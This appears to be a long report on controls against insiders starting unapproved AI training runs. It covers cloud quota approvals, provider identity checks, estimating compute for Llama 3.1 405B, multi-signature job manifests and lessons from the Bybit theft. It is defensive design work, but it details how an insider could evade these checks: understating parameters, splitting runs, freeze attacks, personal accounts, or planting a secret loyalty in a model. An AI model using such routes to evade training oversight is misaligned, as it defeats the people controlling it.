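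Previously, the administrators who manage staff logins could have defeated the product's quorum by resetting the approvers' credentials and voting in their names. AWS (2026) announced in February that approvers now have to enter a six-digit code from an email within ten minutes. An administrator who also runs the company's email could presumably still collect the codes. For a contract like this one, the provider would do better to confirm each officer's identity through a channel that nobody else at the developer controls.

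The contract would also have to cover several other ways of getting more GPUs. AWS would need to freeze automatic quota increases, which might otherwise slowly raise a busy account's limit above four machines without any request. Employees can also request some increases by opening a support case, which the policy above doesn't block. The cap would have to apply to all regions and accounts combined, since ten accounts with four machines each have 320 GPUs. It would also have to include AWS's other products, because SageMaker, its managed machine-learning service, has separate quotas for training jobs.

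A dishonest employee could instead open a personal account, outside the developer's organisation and its policies. The default quota of zero helps here, because the employee would have to persuade AWS to allow any accelerators. But AWS would treat the employee as an ordinary new customer and would have no reason to consult the developer's officers.

### Proposals to make providers a formal check

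Several proposals would require providers to check on their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. It compares cloud providers to airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and proposes four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store basic facts about each customer's compute use. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and whether their reports match their use. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off compute for customers who break the rules.

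The last role comes closest to a launch-time check. One of the paper's examples is a provider that refuses access to a developer without the required licence. This check would apply to the company, so it would not stop an employee of a licensed developer from starting an unapproved run. The provider could catch that employee only if it knew which runs the developer had approved.

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Providers would also have to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The rule also aimed to let the department prohibit or restrict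 certain foreigners' access to American clouds (National Law Review). Only this last power could block a customer's access, and none of the measures would apply to American developers' own accounts.

AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose summary is based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposed reporting requirement for AI training was based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order that a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists among the government's measures against foreign cyberattacks, so Commerce could probably revive that part of the proposal.

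The department has since turned to export controls, with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues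 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Because it mainly tests the nationality of the company, it does not restrict a rogue employee at a US company.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan called a Compute Pause Button, a set of controls governments could use to halt all training above a chosen amount of compute. Cloud providers would verify the identity of every customer above a threshold, ask what the customer planned to train, and confirm that the project met safety rules. They would have to deny large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified. The paper borrows this approach from banking, where regulators check that banks know their customers, and cites a $1.3 billion fine on TD Bank in 2024 to show that penalties can be serious.

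A provider that asked about each project would come closer to approving individual runs than one that only checked identity. But it would mostly have to trust the customer's description, and an insider could describe a secret run as routine research.

### Reserved capacity, owned data centres and investors

A large developer that needs 500 machines usually reserves them far in advance, sometimes for years. AWS counts ordinary reservations against a customer's quota even while the machines are unused, so the developer needs the full quota before it can make the reservation. The two officers would then approve the quota increase once, perhaps years before anyone had planned the run, and the quota would not block any later run that fits on those machines.

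Even without a reservation, a quota limits how many machines a developer can run, regardless of the jobs on them. Developers often keep rented machines running for months and assign jobs to them with their own scheduler. AWS could refuse to start a machine, but it would not receive a request when a researcher put a new job on one already running.

A contract could get around this by having the provider hold the reserved machines outside the developer's account and release them for one approved run at a time. The developer would still pay for the machines while they sat idle awaiting approval. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 4,000 GPUs idle for two days would cost $384,000. That delay might be tolerable before a six-week run, which would cost about $8 million at the same price, but not before each of the hundreds of experiments that lead up to it.

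Some developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies compute to itself, so that it can't escape them by labelling its use as internal. That would work for records that a regulator can inspect, but it is less convincing as protection against executives, because the managers who operate the data centres and the researchers who want the training run answer to the same chief executive.

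The Compute Pause Button describes a control that would still work there, called offline licensing. Each chip counts its own operations and stops or slows down sharply when it has used up its licensed amount. The owner then needs a new licence from a regulator or treaty body, which can be obtained without an internet connection. In effect, each chip would have a quota that its owner could not raise. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Sturdier versions need redesigned chips or added hardware and several years of research. They also concede that limits on individual chips do not stop someone from splitting a large run into small ones.

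Some developers rent computing from providers that have invested in them, which places them between independent cloud customers and developers that own their data centres. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI. A provider earns money from every quota it raises, and one that owns part of its customer also gains if the resulting model does well. These incentives matter mainly when the chief executive wants an unapproved run, because refusing would mean a quarrel with a major customer over the provider's own investment. If a junior researcher attempts one, the investor has good reason to protect the company by refusing.

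### What a provider can see

A provider that wanted to enforce approvals would know rather little about each job. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data on the hardware to distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute a job has used, though they caution that customers might find ways to disguise their work. Without access to a customer's code and data, providers currently can't tell what a model is learning from or whether the developer has tested it.

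In the example, AWS could therefore see something like a large training run on 500 machines and compare the total compute with what the officers had requested. It could not tell whether the model was the one the officers had approved, or whether someone had added data meant to instil a secret loyalty. A fine-tuning job on four machines would fit within the original quota and be far too small to fall under the schemes that Heim and colleagues have in mind, which target workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more.

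Providers could learn more about their customers' training through confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps code and data encrypted even while a program uses them and can supply attestation. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove facts about their training without showing the provider the data, but they expect this to require more research. Until then, the provider's billing records may be its most useful contribution, because an insider who controls the developer's cluster might delete the local record of a job but could not delete the provider's record of the machines that ran it.

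## Estimating a job's total compute before it starts: Llama 3.1 405B as a worked example

Kubernetes and Slurm can limit how many chips a job uses and for how long. Laws on large training runs count total compute instead, because a new chip can do in one hour what takes an old one several. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). If a company requires approval for runs above such a threshold, the cluster needs an estimate of the job's total compute when a researcher submits it.

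Engineers can estimate a job's total compute from the model or from the hardware. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published the numbers for both methods.

### Counting from the model

Training software processes each token in two steps. In the forward pass the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each of its parameters, another word for weights. In the backward pass the software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, total compute *C* is therefore roughly:

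*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The formula leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to others in the same text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher, but still recommends the simple formula in most cases. The formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on very long texts, which made up only about 5% of Llama's training.

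### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no details of the model:

*C* = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

NVIDIA gives the H100 GPU's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Training never reaches this speed, because chips sometimes have to wait for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that they achieve. Each of Meta's GPUs ran at 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training.

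Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a page that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, reports 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. That is equal to 16,384 GPUs running for 78 days. At 400 trillion operations per second, Meta's speed when it trained on 16,384 GPUs with texts of ordinary length, the total is:

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (400 × 10^12) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 17% more than the first estimate. Attention probably explains some of the gap, since engineers usually include it when they measure speed. Most of the rest is probably lost time, because GPU-hours include time spent waiting for the job to restart after a fault. Meta reports only that more than 90% of the time went into useful training. If the share was 91%, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25, close to the detailed count. But Meta doesn't break down the GPU-hours, so they may also include some fine-tuning.

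The two methods agree less closely for other models. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that their estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.4. Before a run starts, the researcher also has to predict the utilisation, though a short test on the same machines would give a good estimate.

### What a submitter can misstate

The scheduler assigns the chips, so it has reliable figures for their number and type. It also sets the time limit and can stop the job when the time runs out. The researcher supplies the parameter count, token count, number format and expected utilisation.

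If a dishonest researcher declared 40 billion parameters for the Llama run instead of 405 billion, the first formula would give 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. The cluster could catch this by comparing the claimed compute with what the hardware could provide. At peak speed, 30.84 million GPU-hours would provide 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the claim implies a utilisation of 3.4%. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically achieves 20% to 60%.

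A smaller lie would pass. Claiming 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true total is nearly twice that, implies a utilisation of 20%, which is low but believable.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and take their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number. This works well for Llama's real figures, giving 4.1 × 10^25. With the false parameter count, it gives 6.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, even if the hardware estimate is correct. A company worried about dishonest staff should use the higher estimate or a figure that staff cannot influence.

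### A ceiling that needs no trust

No chip can run faster than its peak speed, so a job cannot use more compute than:

chips × peak speed × time limit

The scheduler can calculate this ceiling without input from the researcher. It should use the peak speed for the fastest number format the chip supports, because it cannot detect which format the training program will use. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed.

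| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result in FLOP | Does it rely on the researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Detailed count, including attention | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GPU-hours × expected speed | 4.4 × 10^25 | For the speed |
| GPU-hours × 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | For the number format |
| GPU-hours × 8-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^26 | No |

The last figure is nearly six times the first, so some runs will need approval even though they would never reach the threshold. The 4,000-GPU run from the earlier examples is one of them. On H100s, its six-week ceiling is 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but at 40% of the 16-bit peak it would use only 5.7 × 10^24. The approvers could use the researcher's own estimate to decide whether the run needs a full review.

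Most researchers would never notice the rule. A week-long job on 512 H100s can use at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below 10^25.

The ceiling holds only if the scheduler stops the job at its time limit. Kubernetes sets no time limit on a Job unless the manifest includes one, so the admission rule would have to reject large jobs that don't set one. A request for more time would require recalculating the ceiling. The company also has to add new chips to its table of peak speeds as it buys them.

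### Mixture-of-experts models and smaller number formats

Unlike dense models, many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, *N* in the first formula should be the number of parameters active for each token.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times as much and above the EU's threshold. A dishonest researcher could therefore also misstate the number of active parameters. A reviewer could check the total number from the size of the saved model, but would have to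 read the code or configuration to find the active number. The hardware ceiling is the same whether or not all of a model's parameters are active.

Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double the operations a chip performs in an hour, so a fixed budget in GPU-minutes would allow up to twice the compute. The EU counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues support this approach because, for the same number of operations, models trained with larger number formats perform only slightly better.

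### Reinforcement learning

In RL, much of the compute goes into generating attempts. This is inference, so it needs only the forward pass and costs about 2*N* operations per token. If a model generates *G* tokens and the software trains it on *D* of them, the total is roughly:

*C* ≈ 2 × *N* × *G* + 6 × *N* × *D*

Suppose the software generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on the best ten. Then *G* is ten times *D*, and the total compute is 26 × *N* × *D*. A researcher who counted only the training step would leave out the 77% used for inference.

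The attempts may also get longer as the model learns, which makes *G* hard to predict. The hardware ceiling avoids this problem if it covers all the chips involved. But RL teams often generate the attempts on separate machines, under a separate job, and a check on the training job alone would miss that compute. A system like OpenAI's Control Room could help because each request for model output already carries a job ID, so the company could add up the compute behind those requests.

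### Running totals across restarts

Large runs rarely finish as one unbroken job. Meta counted 466 interruptions to the Llama run during a 54-day period, about one every three hours. Of these, 47 were planned, and most of the others came from faulty hardware. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions.

If each restart had been queued as a new job requesting only the time it used, the average job's compute ceiling would have been about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold, so a check on individual jobs would have let the whole run through. The cluster therefore needs to keep a running total of compute for each project, which would also catch anyone who deliberately splits up a run.

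When a job starts, the cluster can reserve the job's maximum compute from the amount approved for the project. When the job ends, the cluster deducts the compute for the chip time actually used, calculated at peak speed, and releases the rest.

For example, suppose the approvers allow the 4,000-GPU run up to its ceiling of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the job crashes after two weeks. The cluster deducts about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving 1.9 × 10^25. If the researcher resubmits the job with the original six-week limit, the cluster rejects it, but a four-week limit fits within the remaining compute.

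Someone could still continue the training under another project by loading the saved weights. Preventing this requires a record of the compute that went into each set of weights, and any job that loads the weights should start from that total. The scheduler cannot tell which weights a program will load, so it has to rely on the storage system or on users listing the weights honestly in a manifest.

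Inherited totals also make every change to a large model look large. A ten-minute fine-tuning job on Llama 3.1 405B would start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU faced the same problem with companies that modify another company's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for Llama would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could record the inherited total and the compute that a project adds, and set a separate limit for each.

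### Legal thresholds in the EU and California

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Training compute above 10^23 FLOP is one criterion for classifying a model as general-purpose, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

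The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think that developers typically know they will cross it one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. A company with an approval rule would need its estimate at about the same time, so it could use one calculation for both.

Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers may estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model, and should write down their assumptions. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, a margin that allows for estimates made before training is complete. The two ordinary estimates for Llama differ by 17%, so both would fall within that margin.

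Developers have to include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even if they discard some of that data. They can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers
- the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the main model learns from

A scheduler could not easily distinguish most of this work from training, so a company's internal total will tend to be higher than the one it reports to the EU, which is fine for an approval rule.

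California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The revoked Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for its reporting requirement. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is well above the EU's threshold but less than half of California's.

Rahman still listed both figures in May 2026. Erben and colleagues had advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 because the lower one would cover too many older models. Under its timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers on 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

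Neither law requires developers to get permission before a training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks governments might eventually require it, starting with advance notice and moving on to risk assessments and approval by a regulator.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Critics of these thresholds argue that compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. Developers need less of it each year to reach the same level of ability. Models can also perform better by reasoning longer when people use them, which doesn't add to their training compute. Erben and colleagues accept both points, and warn that thresholds would stop working if developers could keep making large improvements to existing models with little extra compute.

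Belfield replies that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover them only after training or even after release. A developer can estimate compute beforehand and use it to decide which runs deserve a closer look. A threshold doesn't have to measure danger accurately to be useful for this. The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk when its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

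This is a good defence of using compute to select new frontier models for review, but a much weaker one for fine-tuning that an insider might do in secret. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of Llama's original training. At Meta's per-GPU training speed, 64 GPUs could do that in under six hours. Rahman describes a proposed international agreement with a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning, which is still about 200 times too high to catch such a job.

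For fine-tuning, the company would do better to base the rule on the job's starting model. It could require approval for any job that changes the weights of its most capable models, however little compute the job needs. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 already depended on the model's abilities.

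## Job manifests signed by several people: lessons from Sigstore's root keys and the Bybit theft

In the Kubernetes and Slurm examples, an approval was a reference number or a budget, and a researcher could use either for a job the approvers had never seen. Having the approvers sign the job manifest itself would close much of this gap. The cluster would run a large job only if it matched a manifest signed by enough authorized approvers.

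This design is a proposal. OpenAI has described job IDs tied to approved safety cases and a rule that several people must approve access to model weights, but in its accounts of these controls it does not mention a training manifest signed by several people. The design's parts are used elsewhere, mainly in systems that distribute software or guard cryptocurrency.

### How digital signatures work

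A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she gives out. Signing software combines the private key with a file to produce a signature, a short string of characters. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced this signature for this file. If someone changes even one character in the file, the check fails.

The data for a training run may fill thousands of disks, so approvers would sign its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to construct different data with the same hash, so signing the hash commits the approvers to every byte of the data.

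A valid signature proves only that somebody used the private key on the file, not that the key's owner read the file or was the one who signed it. Companies can make keys harder to steal by keeping each one in a small hardware device that signs files without releasing the key.

### What the manifest contains

A manifest for the 4,000-GPU run might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```yaml
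approval: run-0142
purpose: Pretrain a general-purpose language model
submitter: alice
cluster: west-1
code: sha256:9c41...e07b
data: sha256:52fa...1d90
config: sha256:e813...46ac
starting_weights: none
accelerators: 4000 x H100
time_limit_hours: 1008
expires: 2027-01-31T00:00:00Z
one_time_number: 7f3a91c2d05e
```

The `code` hash identifies the packaged training program, and the `config` hash identifies its settings. For `data`, the company can hash a list of every data file's size and hash. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, uses such lists so that nobody has to sign the individual files.

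The accelerator count and time limit cap the run's compute, and the `starting_weights` field shows whether the job would fine-tune one of the company's most capable models. Software can't check the stated purpose, but an auditor can later compare it with what the team did. The expiry date is the last day on which the run may start, so nobody can use a forgotten approval a year later.

If an engineer corrects one line of the configuration, its hash changes and the signatures no longer cover the job. Teams often adjust a few settings during a long run, so the manifest could list these separately with permitted ranges. Any other change would need new signatures.

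Signing ties the approval to one exact version of the dataset. It does not expose data that an insider planted before the approval, but if the company keeps a copy of that version, investigators can later examine exactly what the approvers signed for, and the insider cannot pass off a clean version as the original.

### Checking the signatures at launch

On Kubernetes, the company could check the signatures with a Kueue controller, a program that can hold a job while the approvers read the manifest and evict it later if they change their minds. Slurm could run a similar program just before it allocates machines to a job.

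Under a 3-of-5 rule, the program would take these steps:

1. It checks each signature against a list of the approvers' public keys, and rejects the job if fewer than three approvers have signed.
2. It rejects the job if the manifest has expired or someone has already used its one-time number.
3. It compares the job request with the manifest, including the submitter, the program's hash, the number of GPUs and the time limit.
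4. It records the one-time number as used and lets the job proceed.

If a researcher raises the number of GPUs in the manifest after the approvers have signed it, the job fails step 1. If she raises it only in the job request, the job fails step 3. The cluster needs further controls to prove that the machines then load the approved program and data.

Under The Update Framework, each key counts only once towards the threshold, so one person can't reach it by signing repeatedly with the same key. Someone with two registered keys would still count as two approvers, so the company has to make sure that each person on the list has exactly one.

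The one-time number prevents a researcher from launching a second run with the same manifest, because the first launch would use it up. The example also names the cluster, since several clusters would otherwise need a shared record of used numbers. Restarts after a crash would not need new signatures as long as they fit within the run's remaining compute budget.

### Withdrawing an approval

A signature stays mathematically valid forever, so an approver cannot withdraw it. People who share cryptocurrency wallets have the same problem. *Multisig SOP*, a set of procedures for such wallets, warns against signing transactions with very high sequence numbers, because the signatures can still be used until the wallet's ordinary activity passes those numbers. An expiry date on the manifest limits the danger, but it doesn't help if the approvers discover a problem before that date.

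The company therefore needs a list of withdrawals that the checking program reads before each launch and at intervals during the run. The simplest rule is to recount the signatures and stop the run if fewer than three remain. One withdrawal would then stop a run that three of the five people signed, while a run that all five signed would stop only after three withdrawals. OpenAI's proposed guidelines are stricter, since any one of the senior reviewers can veto a run.

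An insider might try to hide a withdrawal by giving the checking program last week's list. This is called a freeze attack. The Update Framework counters it with an automated process that regularly signs a short-lived statement identifying the current files. For training approvals, the checking program would refuse new launches once the latest statement expired. Runs already under way could have a grace period, because stopping 4,000 GPUs whenever the signing service broke down would be expensive.

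The key that signs these statements has to be on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal. A thief could use it to conceal a withdrawal until someone noticed the theft, but not to approve a job.

### Sigstore's root keys

The list of approvers is an obvious target, because anyone who can add three keys of their own to it no longer needs the real approvers. The equivalent in The Update Framework is a "root" file that lists the valid keys and the number of signatures required. A new version of this file must meet the signature requirements of both the old version and the new one, so a single administrator cannot replace the keyholders. Its version number must also be exactly one higher.

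The best-known working example is Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software and checking signatures. Sigstore has five root keyholders, each with a hardware key, and by default three of them must sign a change. Its *Existing Signer* instructions tell keyholders to plug the key into a computer in front of them and warn about signing over a remote connection.

Sigstore chose its keyholders partly for independence. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the five keyholders for the first signing ceremony as coming from a range of backgrounds, industries and companies. Keyholders now serve in rotation and include people from academic institutions, according to Sigstore's *Security model*.

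A developer could copy most of this. Board members or outside auditors could hold the root keys and use them only to sign changes to the list of approvers. The people who approve individual runs would have separate keys. If thieves stole three of the approvers' keys, the root keyholders could replace those keys. The Update Framework warns that recovery is nearly impossible once someone has stolen enough root keys, and recommends keeping them offline.

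The company would also benefit from an arrangement described in *Signing Keys*, part of the manual for Repository Service for TUF, a tool based on the same specification. All the root keyholders must use their keys at the initial ceremony, but later changes need only the threshold number of them. The company would learn on the first day that every key works, and could still make changes when a keyholder was ill.

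Sigstore's keyholders sign short files, mostly lists of keys and of other files, that they can check fairly mechanically. Approvers of a training run have to judge whether a large and complicated project is acceptable, perhaps several times a month. Sigstore is therefore good evidence that a quorum of hardware keys is practical, but much weaker evidence about how well busy people would review training runs.

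### Separate signatures or one joint signature

Instead of collecting three signatures, the company could have three approvers jointly produce one, called a threshold signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a way to do this.

FROST divides one private key into shares, using a simple fact about curves. Any three points determine a curve of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², while two points leave *a* completely open. For a 3-of-5 rule, *a* is the private key and each approver receives one point on the curve. Signing then takes two rounds:

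1. Each participating approver generates secret random numbers for this signature and sends matching public values to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the manifest and all the public values. Each approver uses their share of the key to calculate a share of the signature, and the coordinator adds the shares together.

The approvers never assemble the private key, and the coordinator doesn't learn it. The resulting signature passes the same check as one person's ordinary signature, so the checking program needs only one public key and no code for counting signatures. That would help meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify.

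FROST also has practical drawbacks. If a "trusted dealer" creates the shares, that person or machine briefly has the whole key and could approve anything. The approvers can avoid this by generating the key jointly. A participant can spoil a signing attempt by sending a bad share or dropping out halfway. Connolly and colleagues state that protecting against quantum computers is not a goal of the protocol.

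The more important difference is who can later find out which people signed. Anyone who has the manifest and the list of public keys can identify the signers from separate signatures, but a FROST signature looks the same whichever three approvers made it. Blockchain Commons' *FROST vs MuSig2* presents this as a privacy feature that gives signers deniability, but a company should not want them to have it if an approved run turns out to contain a hidden loyalty.

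Boneh and Komlo make a similar point about banks in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*. If a transfer that requires approval from three of five executives proves fraudulent, the bank needs to know which three approved it. They also propose a compromise, a joint signature that hides the signers from everyone except the holder of a secret tracing key.

| Method | What the scheduler checks | Who can identify the signers later |
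|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | At least three signatures against five public keys | Anyone with the manifest and the list of keys |
| FROST | One signature against one public key | Nobody, from the signature alone |
| Joint signature with tracing | One signature against one public key | The holder of the tracing key |

One reason for some secrecy about who signed is that an executive who wants a run could see from the signatures which two people had withheld theirs, and pressure them next time. Giving the tracing key to an outside auditor would make this harder, although whoever combines the shares would also learn who had signed.

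Separate signatures are probably the better choice for most developers. Their main drawback is that each signer makes the approval longer, but a common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, so three take up 192 bytes, which is negligible for a training run. Approvers can also sign days apart, without a coordinator or a second round.

### How often a quorum gets it wrong

Suppose that all the named approvers review a job that they ought to reject, and that each wrongly approves it with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the job passes if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

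3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3 ≈ 0.0073

Under a 3-of-5 rule, it passes if three, four or five err:

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012

The numbers 3, 10 and 5 count the different groups of people who could make the mistake. The same method gives the chance that enough approvers are available. If each is available on a given day with probability 0.9, again independently, the rules compare as follows:

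| Rule | Bad job gets approved | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 on both measures, but it takes up two more people's time. Requiring all five would in theory almost eliminate errors, but the team would have to wait for somebody on about four days in ten.

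These error rates depend heavily on independence. Suppose the approvers share a manager who wants the run, and that for 2% of bad jobs he leans on them and they all sign. Each approver's overall error rate is still 5%, so in the remaining cases each errs independently with a probability of about 3.1%. The 3-of-5 rule now fails with probability:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00027 ≈ 0.020

That is 2%, about 17 times the earlier figure. The 2-of-3 rule fails 2.3% of the time, so the two extra approvers now make little difference. Even the 5-of-5 rule cannot get below 2%, because the manager's pressure affects everybody at once.

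Adding one independent signer helps more than adding several subordinates. If the company also requires a signature from an outside auditor who errs 5% of the time, independently of the staff, the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.1%. The Update Framework already supports separate groups of keys with their own thresholds, so a checking program could require signatures from three of five staff and one of two auditors. Under that rule, a bad job would get through about 0.2% of the time, and enough people would be available to sign on 98% of days.

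Real approvers will do worse than this if someone is trying to deceive them. A dishonest researcher can study what approvers tend to miss and describe the job accordingly, and a description that fools one approver may well fool the others.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of its accounts. Two other executives also had to sign off on it. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer called to tell him the money was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

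Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, a product that keeps funds in a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Bybit's program released money only after at least three authorised people had signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves used a compromised computer belonging to one of Safe's developers to alter the web page where customers review transactions. The thieves did not steal the signers' keys or break the signature check.

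The page worked normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signing, then put the original details back next to the new signature. The substitute transaction made Bybit's program run the thieves' code, which replaced the program with one they controlled.

Zhou was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he later said that the web address was genuine and the details on the page looked correct, but that he had not checked the transaction on his hardware device's screen.

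The quorum rule worked, in that three authorised people had signed the transaction the blockchain carried out. But the web page they all relied on had shown them a different transaction, so one break-in was enough to deceive all three. This is another form of the shared manager problem, and requiring five signatures through that page would not have solved it.

Checking the hardware devices carefully might have prevented the theft. But Rivas and colleagues point out that the most important difference was a single field that changed from 0 to 1. The rest was mostly long, easily confused strings of characters, and Bybit had deliberately made a similar type of transaction on 14 January. Rivas and colleagues think designers should expect people to sign data they cannot read, which is known as blind signing.

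*Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how to check a transaction properly. The signer examines it on one computer, compares its hash with the one on the hardware device, and then repeats the check on a second computer. Trail of Bits considers this an impossible burden for users on every transaction. Radiant Capital had already lost about $50 million in October 2024, before the Bybit theft, when hackers showed its signers legitimate details and sent other data to their devices.

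### What approvers have to see

Each approver should therefore read a description generated from the exact file their key will sign, on a device that neither the requesting team nor the approval website can alter. This is easy for short fields. The device can show "4,000 H100s for 42 days, starting from no existing weights" and ask for confirmation. It should refuse to sign if the manifest contains any field it cannot display, since one overlooked field was enough to allow the Bybit theft.

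Hashes are harder to review, because nobody can judge a dataset from 64 characters. The approver's software should use the hash to fetch the code and configuration, recalculate the hash, and show what has changed since the last approved version. For the data, approvers need a readable summary of the sources, their sizes and anything new. Someone outside the requesting team should check the summary against the files, and the manifest should include the summary's hash so that everyone signs the same description.

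The cryptocurrency industry has adopted a similar solution. In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security companies and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard for displaying transactions in readable form. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) presents the standard as a way to end blind signing. A false description could mislead signers as badly as an altered web page, so independent reviewers can vouch for each description's accuracy, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*.

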